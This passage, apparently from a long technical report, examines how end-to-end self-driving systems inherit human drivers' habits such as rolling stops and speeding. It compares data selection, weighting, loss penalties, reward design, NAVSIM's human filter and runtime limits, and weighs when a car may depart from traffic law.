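Publicity also influenced what the labellers worked on. Four of the former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts, and one such project dealt with railway crossings. InsideEVs cites an earlier Business Insider report that labellers had to prioritize faults experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of their drives. Relying on publicity is a quick way to find embarrassing errors but a poor way to find habits that most drivers share, because few people film a car when it drives as they would.

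### Li Auto's 3% and other developers

Li Auto starts by selecting drivers. Lang said in a 2024 interview that only 3% of the company's 800,000 owners, or about 24,000 people, met its standard for training data (published in English in KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*). Recordings from these drivers, together with those it already had, gave Li Auto millions of clips. In *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla* (Chai, 2024), Lang repeated the 3% figure and said that the network only needed to be told to drive like an "experienced driver".

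The company's product and vehicle evaluation teams set the standard by their own judgement. According to Lang, even highly skilled drivers are unsuitable if they often accelerate or brake sharply, swerve, or trigger the automatic emergency braking. These are sensible signs of a bad driver, but someone who cruises smoothly at 10 mph over the limit and rolls gently through every junction would show none of them. A full stop takes more braking than a roll, so a preference for smoothness might even count slightly against drivers who stop.

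But smooth drivers may well be more law-abiding than average, since some bad habits, such as speeding and running stop signs, tend to go together. Li Auto could check this by comparing how often its chosen 3% and its other owners speed, but it has apparently not published such a comparison.

By July 2025, the company had changed its idea of the ideal driver. Li Xiang, its chief executive, said that a "veteran driver" may find his own driving comfortable when his passengers don't. According to 42HOW, the new standard was a professional chauffeur fit to carry state guests, so that nobody would be dissatisfied. This probably makes for a gentler ride, but the standard is still based on the experience of people in the car, not on that of others, such as a pedestrian who had to wait at a crossing.

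Li Auto's 2024 system handled traffic law partly in a separate vision-language network, trained on traffic regulations and driving-test materials. The driving network, trained on owners' paths, could query it for advice three or four times a second, but 42HOW reports that the driving network had trouble interpreting the advice. Training one network on the law evidently doesn't guarantee that the other will follow it.

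Other developers have disclosed less about their criteria. Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, advertises automated tools that filter and label huge amounts of data from production cars, but doesn't say what it counts as good driving. comma.ai began with ordinary drivers, and observers worried that average drivers would teach its software to drive unsafely. George Hotz, the company's founder, replied that the system would grow smarter as it gathered more data, according to Fortune (2017). More data could help with the concern of Venkat Krovi, an engineering professor quoted in the same article, that the car would meet cases it had never seen. But more recordings of the same drivers would contain their habits in the same proportions, so the worry about average driving would remain.

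### Filtering, weighting and style labels

Once a developer has grades for its clips, it can use them in training in several ways. The simplest is filtered cloning, which discards the bad clips and copies the rest. Weighted cloning keeps every clip but lets some count for more. The network then minimises

E[−w(o, a) log π(a | o)],

where w(o, a) is the weight of a clip with observation o and action a. With unlimited data, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to w(o, a) p(a | o), the weight times the share of drivers who took the action. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is either 0 or 1.

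Developers cannot grade millions of clips by hand, so they may train another network to score them. Chen and colleagues describe methods in which such a network, called a discriminator, learns to recognise poor demonstrations and reduces their weight. Some related methods first need a separate set of examples with confidence ratings, which are hard to obtain. The scores can be no better than the examples they come from. If graders give comfortable driving high scores, the network will learn to do the same, and will apply that standard to far more driving than the graders saw.

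A developer can also keep the bad clips and label them as such. For example, each clip could be labelled "stops" or "rolls", with the label given to the network as an extra input. In the car, engineers fix the label at "stops". The network still learns to steer and recognise junctions from the clips of rolling stops, but it no longer has to average their speeds with those of lawful drivers.

The label has to describe the right thing, however. Researchers more often label driving style, and a calm driver may roll through stop signs as regularly as an aggressive one. StyleDrive, a 2025 dataset of 30,000 real scenarios listed by Xu and colleagues, would be useful for training a car to drive calmly or briskly, but not necessarily lawfully. If driving is instead labeled "good" whenever nothing went wrong, a driver who rolled past a blocked view and happened to meet nobody gets a good label.

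The best experimental evidence on whether selecting recordings improves a policy's driving habits is mixed. In the thesis on motorway driving, the choice of recordings changed how often the GAIL policy broke the rules but hardly affected the behaviour-cloning policy. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers record which clips went into each version of a network, so that they can trace improvements or declines to the clips they added or removed. A company with such records could test its own selection far better than outsiders can.

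### A method that repairs bad demonstrations

Filtering loses whatever was useful in the discarded recordings. Chen and colleagues try to repair such recordings instead, using a method called DMDR. It first trains two autoencoders, networks that compress a sample into a short code and then reconstruct it. One is trained on the states a robot observed and the other on the actions it took. Each learns by minimising the squared difference between the sample and its reconstruction.

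The program then gives each code an outlier score, which is higher when the space around the code is emptier than the space around its nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues score the codes rather than the reconstruction errors to keep actions that are rare but essential, such as a robot arm grasping an object. The lower-scoring half of the samples counts as clean. States and actions get separate labels, so a recording can have a clean state with a noisy action, or the reverse.

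Two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in small steps, repair the noisy samples. They train only on the clean state-action pairs. One reconstructs an action from its state, and the other reconstructs a state from its action. Other networks estimate how much noise each sample contains, which determines how many repair steps it gets. The policy then trains on the clean and repaired samples together.

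In tests on robot arms, dexterous hands and walking robots, DMDR outperformed the existing methods on every task. It improved ordinary behaviour cloning as well as two newer kinds of imitation learning. Its advantage also held for several kinds of noise, including biased noise and mixtures from different sources.

These results are good evidence that the method can undo random damage, since the researchers assumed that noise affected each state or action with a small probability. But when most drivers share a habit, repair could do more harm than filtering. Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers roll through a junction and the program flags the 20 full stops as noisy. The repair model has learned from the rolls what drivers do there, so it may turn the full stops into rolls as well, which would raise the share of rolls in the training set from 80% to 100%.

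### How much weight a rare full stop needs

A developer that already knows which clips show full stops can calculate how much more they should count. If they make up a share p of the clips and should make up a share t of the total weight, while each roll has a weight of 1, then each full stop needs the weight

w = t(1 − p) / ((1 − t)p).

The table gives the weights for targets of 50% and 95%. Its last column shows the effective sample size for 10,000 clips at the 95% target. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted clips that would give about as reliable an average, and it equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares.

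| Clips with a full stop | Weight for a 50% target | Weight for a 95% target | Effective number of clips out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 76 | 2,215 |
| 5% | 19 | 361 | 554 |
| 2% | 49 | 931 | 222 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 3,781 | 55 |

A policy that always picks the most likely action will learn to stop fully if full stops carry just over 50% of the weight in the training data. A policy that samples its actions would still roll through one stop sign in twenty if full stops carried 95%. Engineers who choose such a target are in effect writing a rule about stop signs into the training data, which is the kind of offline "glue code" that Mobileye criticises.

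The last column shows how many clips the weighted data is effectively worth. When 2% of the clips show full stops, 10,000 clips are worth about 222, which is hardly better than discarding every rolling stop and keeping the 200 full stops. Everything else in those 200 clips gets the same extra weight. If 40 of them come from one commuter who always stops a car's length short of the line, her share of the total weight rises from 0.4% to 19%. The network may also memorise the few junctions where these clips were filmed, and learn to stop when it sees a particular hedge or shopfront.

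Heavy weighting also magnifies labelling errors. Suppose that graders correctly label the 200 full stops but mistake 1% of the 9,800 rolls, or 98 of them, for full stops. The engineers count 298 full stops, give each a weight of 619 and believe that full stops carry 95% of the total weight. Real full stops carry only about 64%. Tesla can largely avoid such mistakes by using the speed its cars record instead of the graders' judgement.

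A single weight may also be too small where the habit is strongest. Drivers in the New Zealand study stopped 68% of the time when there was conflicting traffic and 17% when there was none. If half the clips came from each situation, a weight of about 26 would bring the overall share of full stops to 95%, but the share would be 98% at the busy junctions and only 84% at the empty ones. Engineers who want 95% at both have to calculate a separate weight for each, so they need to know which circumstances affect drivers' behaviour.

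Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Engineers could train steering on the clips of rolling stops but ignore the speed in them near the stop line, since those drivers steered correctly. The network would then learn its speed near the line from the full stops alone, and its steering from all 10,000 clips. This would not add examples of stopping, though, and if only 2% of drivers stop, the cheapest remedy may be to pay some people to drive routes with stop signs and come to a full stop at each one.

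### What strict selection discards

Copying drivers who never brake hard makes for a pleasant ride, but these drivers seldom show a car how to get out of danger. Lang said in 2025 that human driving data come mostly from routine trips in daylight and clear weather, while dangerous situations are scarce and hard to collect. Li Auto's selection of drivers probably makes them even scarcer. An owner who often triggers emergency braking may be careless, or may drive every day on a road where other people are careless. You can't tell which from a count of braking events, and dropping the owner removes good reactions along with the bad driving.

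Selecting clips has a clear advantage for emergencies. A grader can judge the driver's response separately from what caused the emergency, and keep the last two seconds of a clip even if the first five show the driver tailgating. This takes more work than computing a smoothness score, but there are far fewer emergencies to grade than stops at stop signs.

Researchers who look for rare situations select clips in almost the opposite way to Li Auto. *Impromptu VLA* kept about 80,000 of more than two million clips from eight public datasets, or roughly 4%, choosing those that fell into four categories of difficult, unstructured scenes. Networks trained on these clips improved substantially on established tests. The categories describe the scene, not the driver's conduct, so a developer using the same approach would still have to check how the drivers behaved in the clips it kept.

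Developers can also simulate the trouble missing from the recordings. For ChauffeurNet in 2018, Waymo's researchers displaced the car from its recorded path and had it return, because they wanted "to simulate the bad rather than just imitate the good" (quoted in The Register, 2018). Since the displaced paths rejoin the good driver's path, a developer can use them without adding worse drivers to the training set.

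Li Auto now generates whole scenes. According to 42HOW, it can turn a recording of an ordinary motorway toll gate into a rainy night, a foggy day or dusk, and it produces variants of scenes that its network got wrong. The recorded path may still be right when only the weather changes. But if the generated scene adds a car that cuts in, no human driver has responded to it, so the developer needs another way to decide what the self-driving car should have done. Lang said Li Auto moved to reinforcement learning because of the limits of imitation. Reinforcement learning can train the network in such scenes by scoring its driving.

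## Correcting the policy with penalties, rewards and limits

Besides choosing better recordings for the policy to copy, developers can change what training rewards, so that a full stop scores higher than a rolling stop even if every recorded driver rolled through. They can add a small penalty to the imitation loss or, at the other extreme, train without human demonstrations. Either way, the correction enforces only the rules that developers write into it.

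### Penalties added to the imitation loss

ChauffeurNet had penalties for collisions and for leaving the road in 2018. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to Enhance Traffic Rule Compliance of Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to traffic law. Their policy, P-CSG, copied a program driving in the CARLA simulator, and the program itself sometimes ran red lights and stop signs. They also noticed that the ordinary loss may rise very little when a policy commits such a violation, however serious the consequences. So they added three terms to it:

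L + λ₁P_red + λ₂P_stop + λ₃P_curve.

When a red light applies to the car, the penalty is P_red = Σₜ cₜ max(0, yₜ − y_line), where yₜ is how far ahead the car plans to be at step t, y_line is the distance to the stop line, and the weights cₜ add up to one. This penalty is zero if the whole plan stays behind the line. Near a stop sign, the penalty is P_stop = max(0, v − ε), where v is the planned speed and ε is a limit close to zero. In bends, the penalty is P_curve = sin(Δδ) max(0, v − v₀), where Δδ is the change of direction between frames and v₀ is the speed below which turning is not penalized.

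Of the hundred drivers at the stop sign, 80 roll at 5 mph and 20 stop. If training penalises the absolute error, as P-CSG does, a policy that passes at v mph has an average loss of 0.8(5 − v) + 0.2v, or 4 − 0.6v, which is lowest at 5 mph. Adding a penalty λv on speed changes the total to 4 + (λ − 0.6)v, so the car still rolls at 5 mph when λ is below 0.6 and stops only if λ exceeds 0.6. With squared error, the best speed is 4 − λ/2, which falls gradually as λ increases and reaches zero only at λ = 8.

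The threshold hardly depends on how rare full stops are. If 99.5% of drivers roll instead of stopping fully, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.99, whereas a developer who reweights the clips must count each full stop 199 times to balance the rolling stops. A penalty does not need examples of good driving, so a few unusual drivers don't end up dominating the training set.

In CARLA, P-CSG achieved a driving score of 59.1 out of 100, against 37.3 for the same network without the penalties. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with every collision and violation. That factor rose from 0.54 to 0.68 with the penalties, but the gain is uncertain because the factor varied so much between runs of the network without them. Zhou and colleagues do not report red lights and stop signs separately. Raising or lowering any one of the penalty weights reduced the driving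 score, and the researchers found that large penalties disturbed the car's behaviour in other situations.

The simulator gave the training program the location of each stop line and the signs that applied. With real recordings, developers need a map or labels to supply this information, and if a sign is missing from them, the policy gets no penalty for ignoring it. The label must also switch off once the car has stopped. Otherwise the penalty discourages the car from setting off again, which could produce the kind of long wait that early users of Tesla's version 12 complained about.

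### Scoring a menu of paths

Some rules are easier to check in a simulation than to write as a smooth formula. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave its policy a fixed set of up to 8,192 four-second paths, obtained by clustering 700,000 recorded ones. Before training, a simulator used the true positions of everything in each training scene to score every path for collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress. The network then learned to predict, from camera and laser data, both these scores and how close each path was to the human driver's.

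In the car, the network combines its predictions and picks the path with the best total. The researchers searched for the best weights and found that imitation should have a low weight, between 0.01 and 0.1. The weights for collisions and for leaving the road were between 0.1 and 1, and the other scores together had a weight between 1 and 10. On NAVSIM, Hydra-MDP scored 86.5, compared with 80.9 for a similar policy that only imitated, and the share of plans that stayed on the road rose from 89.1% to 96.0%.

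When the rules score two paths equally, imitation still determines which one the policy chooses. Hydra-MDP had no rules for traffic lights or stop signs, so on an empty road, rolling through a stop sign and stopping fully would differ only in progress, comfort and closeness to the human path. If the human driver rolled through, rolling would score higher at least on closeness to the human path.

The researchers soon found that their planned paths broke traffic rules the scores did not cover. *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added scores for traffic lights, keeping to the lane, and consistency between successive plans. The traffic-light score is zero if the path goes over a crosswalk on red within the next four seconds and one otherwise. The design can take further rules, and a stop-sign score would be an obvious addition, but the paper does not include one.

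### Preferring the safer of two similar paths

DriveDPO also picks from a menu, but trains the probabilities of the paths directly. Shang and colleagues first give each path a target probability proportional to

Sim(a)^w₁ × PDMS(a)^w₂,

where Sim(a) measures how close path a is to the human's, PDMS(a) is its NAVSIM score, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Because the two factors multiply, a path with a score of zero gets a probability of zero, even if it exactly matches what the human did.

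In the second stage, they sample several paths from the trained policy and form a pair. The preferred path, a⁺, has the highest target probability. The rejected one, a⁻, is the path closest to the human's among those with a low NAVSIM score, so it looks human but is unsafe. Training then minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻))]),

where π is the policy, π₀ a fixed reference copy, β a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy moves probability from the rejected path to the preferred one. Researchers call the method direct preference optimisation, and developers of language models use it too.

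The second stage teaches the policy most about paths that imitation cannot distinguish, such as two nearly identical overtaking manoeuvres, one of which clips a parked car. In a comparison by Lian and colleagues, it raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0. But a path can be rejected only for something the score measures. The first version of NAVSIM's score, which DriveDPO used, covers neither red lights nor stop signs, so a harmless-looking roll through either could easily be preferred.

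### PaIR-Drive: reinforcement learning beside imitation

Reinforcement learning usually comes after imitation. According to Shang and colleagues, BC-SAC, a method from Waymo researchers and others, starts from an imitation policy and fine-tunes it in a simulation built from real driving. Lian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning in this order can make the policy worse at what it did well, and that the result remains constrained by the policy it started from. Their method, PaIR-Drive, trains the imitation and reinforcement learning parts separately.

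One network learns to copy the human path in the usual way. A second learns to improve a given path, which during training is the human's. It generates small changes for several intentions, such as moving left, moving right, speeding up or slowing down. Each changed path branches again a little later, and the program keeps the more promising branches, forming a tree of alternatives around the original.

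The NAVSIM simulator drives these alternatives and gives each a reward r. The program then compares it with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes paths with a positive A more likely and paths with a negative A less likely. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no separate estimate of the reward to expect in a scene. Results improved with larger groups, up to the 15 paths the researchers chose.

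In the car, the second network has no human path to improve, so it starts from the first network's plan. There is also no simulator, so a third network, trained to predict the simulator's rewards, picks the final path.

The researchers first tested whether PaIR-Drive could correct human driving. They gave it the recorded paths from scenes where human drivers had scored below 80. Traffic-light compliance rose from 70.4 to 77.5, lane keeping from 46.2 to 66.5, and the overall score from 50.0 to 60.8. Consistency between successive plans, which the benchmark counts as comfort, fell from 56.6 to 49.3.

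This is an improvement, but about three-quarters of the traffic-light failures remained. Some may be labelling errors, which changing the path can't fix. The method also makes only limited changes to a given path, and slowing down slightly doesn't help a driver who is already crossing on red. The paths came straight from the recordings, so these figures don't measure a policy that had learned to run lights.

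Starting from learned policies, PaIR-Drive raised one planner's score on NAVSIM's second version from 79.7 to 86.6, compared with 83.8 for ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO. It raised a stronger planner's score from 84.3 to 87.9. Part of the benefit comes from the third network, since letting it choose among the stronger planner's own paths alone gave 87.0.

### Training without demonstrations

A policy that never copies human drivers can't inherit their habits by imitation. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a policy, ZTRS, on real camera images. Reinforcement learning from a random start normally struggles with this task because random attempts seldom find a good path among so many. ZTRS instead tries every path in a set of 16,384. The researchers computed each path's NAVSIM score in every training scene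 beforehand, some 1.7 billion scores for about 103,000 scenes.

Training follows the gradient

g = Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s),

where s is the scene, π(a | s) the probability of path a, and Ψ its score after subtracting the average and rescaling. Every path that scores above average becomes more likely at every step. A standard method that samples paths from the same menu reached 75.0 and 72.6 in two training runs, while ZTRS reached 85.3 and 85.5.

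Copying human drivers with the same kind of network scored 86.2, so the demonstrations raised the score on ordinary scenes by about a point. On a harder set, ZTRS scored 45.5, while a similar planner that had learned from people scored 41.7. Imitating the best-scoring path in each scene instead of the human's scored only 76.7. Many paths score almost equally well, so the best one can change from one moment to the next, and the policy learns to waver.

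ZTRS still relies partly on human driving, because it chooses from a menu of clustered human paths. It learns from rewards when to use each one. A car can speed on a 30 mph street if the menu includes faster paths and no reward term penalizes them. The NAVSIM score has no term for the speed limit.

Policies can learn to drive in simulation without any recorded paths. Li and colleagues name two, GigaFlow and CaRL, that learned robust driving from scratch. GigaFlow used self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other and all learn from the results. Both policies receive a list of the objects, lanes and signals around the car instead of camera images, so engineers still have to connect them to a perception system.

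A policy trained by self-play could also learn the rolling stop on its own, because rolling is faster when the reward omits stop signs and the other cars cope well with it. A bystander could not tell this from a habit inherited from human drivers, but removing lawbreakers from the recordings would not prevent it.

### How a reward for progress favours the roll

A car that never moves breaks few rules, so nearly every reward includes a term for progress. When Li and colleagues trained ZTRS on the safety terms alone, it scored 63.3 for progress and 72.0 overall. Adding the progress term raised these scores to 83.8 and 82.4, but also slightly increased collisions.

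*NAVSIM* (2024) defines progress as the distance the car covers along its route divided by the distance a rule-based planner could cover safely, capped at 1. Once a policy reaches the cap, it gains nothing by going faster. The progress term doesn't reward speeding if the reference planner keeps to the speed limit, but it can reward a rolling stop.

In NAVSIM's second version, progress has a weight of 5 out of 16. As an invented example, suppose that at an empty junction with a stop sign, the reference planner covers 20 metres in four seconds, a car that rolls through covers 16, and a car that stops fully covers 8. If both cars get full marks for everything else, the one that rolls scores 93.75 out of 100 and the one that stops scores 81.25. A policy trained on this score would learn to roll even from a recording of a driver who stopped. Multiplying the total by a stop-sign term, as the benchmark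 already does for traffic lights, would reduce the rolling car's score to zero.

Researchers often train a policy on the same score they later use to evaluate it. Hydra-MDP, DriveDPO, PaIR-Drive and ZTRS all do this in some form, and *CLOVER* (2026) also uses NAVSIM's score to measure how good a path is. If the score omits a rule, both the training and the test omit it, and the published result doesn't show the omission.

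There is some evidence that these policies learn more than the quirks of the metric. ZTRS also did better than its imitation-trained rival in HUGSIM, a simulator where the car's decisions change what happens next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), which introduced NAVSIM's second version, compared its scores with longer interactive simulations for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89. But the comparison had to leave out traffic lights and lane keeping, which the other simulator did not support, so the result does not cover whether planners obey the lights.

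The traffic-light score is also a poor guide because the standard test evidently contains few scenes where a car has to see the light to avoid running it. Li and colleagues report that a network with no camera, given only the car's own motion, scores 99.6 for traffic lights on this test, compared with 99.8 for ZTRS.

### The human filter in NAVSIM

NAVSIM's second version also forgives a policy for failures that the recorded driver shared. For each term m, Cao and colleagues replace the policy's score with

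filter(policy, human) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(policy) otherwise.

The researchers wanted to excuse labelling errors and justified manoeuvres, but the rule doesn't ask why the human failed.

Suppose that 1,000 test scenes contain a red light and the recorded drivers ran 30 of them.

| Policy | Red lights run | Traffic-light score |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 | 100 |
| Runs the same 30 lights as the drivers | 30 | 100 |
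| Runs 30 lights where the drivers stopped | 30 | 97 |

The filter thus counts the policy's own errors but ignores the violations it copied from human drivers, which are the ones needed to study inherited habits. It also means that the recorded drivers always score 100, as they do in the table that Li and colleagues publish, although Lian and colleagues found many traffic-light failures in the low-scoring scenes.

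The filter hides a copied violation only in scenes where the recorded driver committed it too. A policy that picks the most likely action may turn a common habit into a constant one. It would then also run lights where the recorded driver stopped, and would lose points there. A habit is harder to detect if the policy reproduces it only in the circumstances where people do.

According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter covers eight terms, including collisions, leaving the road, traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It does not apply to the artificial scenes in the second stage of the test, where no human drove. It removes a penalty only when the human driver failed the term completely, so the penalty stands if the human scored one half for driving direction.

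The filter can do more harm in training than in testing. Suppose the human ran a red light, and the policy can either run it too, which has a similarity of 0.9 to the human path, or wait, which has a similarity of 0.1. If a developer uses DriveDPO's formula with equal weights and an unfiltered traffic-light score, running the light scores zero and gets a probability of zero. With the filter on, both paths score 1 for the light. If their other scores are also equal, the probabilities depend only on similarity, and the policy learns to run the light nine times out of ten. ZTRS does not use the filter in training.

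*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) compares models whose overall scores differ by less than half a point, and most of the differences can't be distinguished from zero. That is reassuring about average performance, but a habit that matters in only a few scenes would barely change an average over all of them.

Cao and colleagues warn that the filter may overlook important failures, "since human driving is not always a gold standard for safety", and suggest refining it. Developers could at least publish scores with and without the filter, and review the scenes where it waives a penalty to separate bad labels and justified manoeuvres from plain violations. The filter covers few enough red-light scenes to make this review practical.

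NAVSIM's scene selection has a similar gap. The benchmark leaves out scenes where the human driver scored below 80 on the first version of the score, mainly to remove labelling errors. This also removes drivers who appear to have left the road, but not those who ran a red light, because that version had no term for running red lights.

### Limits applied while driving

Engineers can also leave the habit in the network and stop the car from acting on it. The speed cap in Tesla's European cars is one such limit, and Mobileye's RSS formulas are a more elaborate one.

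A limit for stop signs would be a short rule. If the line is d metres ahead and the car may brake at a metres per second squared, its speed must not exceed √(2ad). The software enforces this limit until the car stops, then lifts it. At 30 mph, with gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the limit has to take effect 45 metres before the line. If the car detects the sign only 15 metres before the line, it must brake three times as hard.

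Enforcing the limit therefore requires code that detects the sign, determines whether it applies to this road, locates the line, and checks whether the car has already stopped. This is hand-written driving code of the sort Musk said version 12 had eliminated. The limit suits inherited habits particularly well, though, because a car that has learned to roll through stop signs has usually read the sign correctly. If the car misreads or misses the sign, the limit fails along with the network, unless it has another source such as a map.

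Hydra-MDP shows that inaccurate perception, rather than the rules themselves, limited how much rule-based checks could improve a policy's driving. Checking an imitation policy's candidate paths against what its own perception had detected raised the NAVSIM score only from 79.7 to 79.9. A rule-based planner given the true positions of everything scored 89.1, more than any learned policy in the same comparison.

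A system that checks the planned path also needs a fallback for when the path fails the check. It can try the policy's next candidate path, but if the policy learned from drivers who all rolled through stops, that path may do the same. Braking is the usual last resort, which is safe at a stop line but not always in the middle of a junction. Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism of InterFuser, a driving network with a separate safety controller, saying that the controller's hand-designed rules may have to change from one system to another.

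A limit can bring the car to a full stop at the stop line, where a policy that copied drivers who roll through stops has learned little about what to do next. Engineers can avoid this problem by keeping the limit on while training the policy in simulation, so that the policy also learns to drive away from a full stop.

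## Which departures from the law a car may copy

A limit that makes the car stop at every stop line enforces a rule few people would dispute. If engineers enforced every traffic rule as strictly, the car would wait behind a broken-down lorry until somebody towed the lorry away, rather than break a rule to pass it. Developers who select drivers, grade clips or write rewards must therefore decide which violations they want the car to learn. Tesla's "five-star Uber driver" and Li Auto's state chauffeur give little guidance on this, because both describe how a ride feels to passengers.

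### Departures that help others and departures that save time

Some violations protect people or get traffic moving again, while others mainly save the driver time. The table compares four violations. The time savings assume that the car brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and that nothing else delays it.

| Violation | What obeying would cost | Who is most at risk from the violation |
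|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double line to pass a stopped lorry | The car and everyone behind it stay stuck | Oncoming traffic |
| Mounting the pavement for an ambulance | The ambulance loses time | Pedestrians |
| Rolling through an empty junction at 5 mph | About one second, plus any time standing still | Anyone the car has failed to notice |
| Driving at 36 mph in a 30 mph zone | 100 seconds over five miles | Pedestrians and cyclists |

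A car that blocks a street or an ambulance harms other people. Stopping fully or driving at a lawful speed delays its occupants a little, but if the car does neither, people outside it bear much of the risk.

Driving recordings do not come with labels showing which departures from the law a car may copy. A driver who passes a stopped lorry and one who overtakes a queue at a red light both cross a double line to get round stationary vehicles. If engineers keep every such clip, they also teach the car to jump queues, but if they discard them all, they lose the examples of passing the lorry. To separate the two cases, somebody has to label why the vehicles ahead were stationary and whether the oncoming lane was clear.

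A car can also depart from a rule for a good reason and misjudge the situation. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could drive at speed into motorway lanes closed for construction. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards. Avoiding a hazard is one of the best reasons to leave a lane, but here it could take the car towards people working on the road.

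### The case for driving as people expect

Drivers predict one another from what people usually do, which is not always what the law requires. At a junction where most drivers roll through, the driver behind may already be looking sideways for cross traffic when the car in front stops completely. On a narrow street, a car that will not cross the centre line to pass a delivery van can trap everyone behind it, and some of those drivers may take risks to get past. One respondent to a British government call for evidence warned that overly cautious automated cars could make human drivers more aggressive, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

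The usual evidence for this argument is that other cars often hit automated ones from behind. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But that percentage doesn't show what the automated cars were doing, or whether obeying a law contributed to the crashes. The Assembly's example is the robotaxi company Cruise, which NHTSA investigated in 2023 because its cars braked hard inappropriately. Cruise fixed this with a software recall.

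The rear-end figures are therefore better evidence for making a car predictable than for having it break the law. A car that brakes gently from 30 mph for a stop sign gives the driver behind nearly seven seconds' warning before it comes to a stop.

Blocked traffic is a more serious problem. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and the company left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. California drivers must treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, so a car that followed the law would have taken its turn and crossed. The state has since decided to fine companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

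The remaining argument is strongest for cases like the stopped lorry, where the car cannot lawfully get past. It is much weaker for rolling stops and speeding, where the car can obey the law and most drivers behind can adjust.

### The case for keeping to the law

A company that trains its cars to roll through stop signs applies that decision to its whole fleet. Suppose that each of the 1.3 million vehicles running FSD in June 2026 passed ten stop signs a day, and that rolling through caused one extra injury per 100 million stop signs. The fleet would then cause an extra injury about every eight days, while a single driver who always rolled through would cause one about every 27,000 years.

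As many human drivers with the same habit would cause just as many injuries, so repetition alone does not make the car's behaviour worse. But no individual driver could foresee an injury from such a small risk, whereas the company could predict that one would happen every week and prevent it with an update. The fleet may also roll through stop signs more often than the drivers it learned from, if its policy always picks the most likely action.

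The expectations in the opposing argument are mostly those of other drivers. A pedestrian at a crossing, or a parent whose child walks along a 20 mph street, may rely on the legal speed limit. They gain nothing when the car saves its passengers a few seconds. Norms that developed among drivers are a poor guide to what these people would accept.

Human drivers also have an excuse for slight speeding that an automated car lacks. Someone doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone may have been watching the road instead of the speedometer, and police tolerances presumably allow for that. The car measures its speed continuously, so if it does 33 mph after reading the limit correctly, its developers either chose that speed or failed to correct it.

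A car that watches every direction at once might roll through an empty junction more safely than a distracted person would, but only if its cameras have seen everyone. A full stop is useful mainly when they have missed someone, such as a cyclist, and that protection is worth the second or two it takes.

### Whether keeping pace with traffic is safer

Many drivers defend speeding by saying that matching the traffic is safer than obeying the limit, and Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed limits to keep up with traffic. The best-known evidence for this claim is a 1964 study by David Solomon, which the Federal Highway Administration describes in a review of speed research. It covered crashes involving 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of American rural highway. Solomon compared the speeds of the crashed cars, taken from accident records, with speeds measured at representative sites on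 the same roads. Crash rates were lowest near the average speed and rose for both slower and faster cars, forming a U-shaped curve.

Many of the slow cars may have been slowing to turn. *Brush up on the Solomon Curve* (2018), an article from a cycling group, reports that the risk of driving slowly was much smaller once researchers removed vehicles that were slowing to turn or turning across traffic, and that the greatest risk was then for cars more than two standard deviations above the mean speed. In an invented example, slow cars make up 2% of traffic but 10 of every 100 crashed cars, so driving slowly looks five times as dangerous as average. If eight of those ten were turning, removing them leaves two slow cars among 92, and nearly all of the extra risk disappears.

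Errors in the speeds could also have bent the curve upwards at both ends, because Solomon compared estimated speeds for the crashed cars with measured speeds for the rest. Suppose that speed had no effect on crashes, that traffic speeds followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 mph, and that the estimates had random errors with the same standard deviation. Cars travelling 12 mph above or below the average would then appear 2.7 times as likely to crash as cars at the average.

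In 1985 the economist Charles Lave compared American states and found that fatal crash rates rose with the spread of speeds but not with the average speed. This does not show that a slow car would be safer matching the traffic, because the same pattern can arise when slow drivers are the safest. Suppose a driver's risk is 1 at 60 mph and doubles with every extra 10 mph. If everyone drives at 60, the average risk is 1. If half drive at 50 and half at 70, their risks are 0.5 and 2, and the average is 1.25. The wider spread raises the average risk only because of the fast drivers, and speeding up the slow ones would raise it further.

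The curve also comes from rural highways, so it is weak evidence about city streets. If a car does 30 mph in a 30 zone where everyone else does 36, a driver coming up from 50 metres behind has almost 19 seconds to notice the difference. If a pedestrian steps out 27 metres ahead, with one second to react and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car doing 30 stops just in time, but a car doing 36 is still travelling at about 23 mph when it reaches her. The World Health Organization's estimate of pedestrian deaths, which Johanna cited for Brussels, also supports keeping to the limit.

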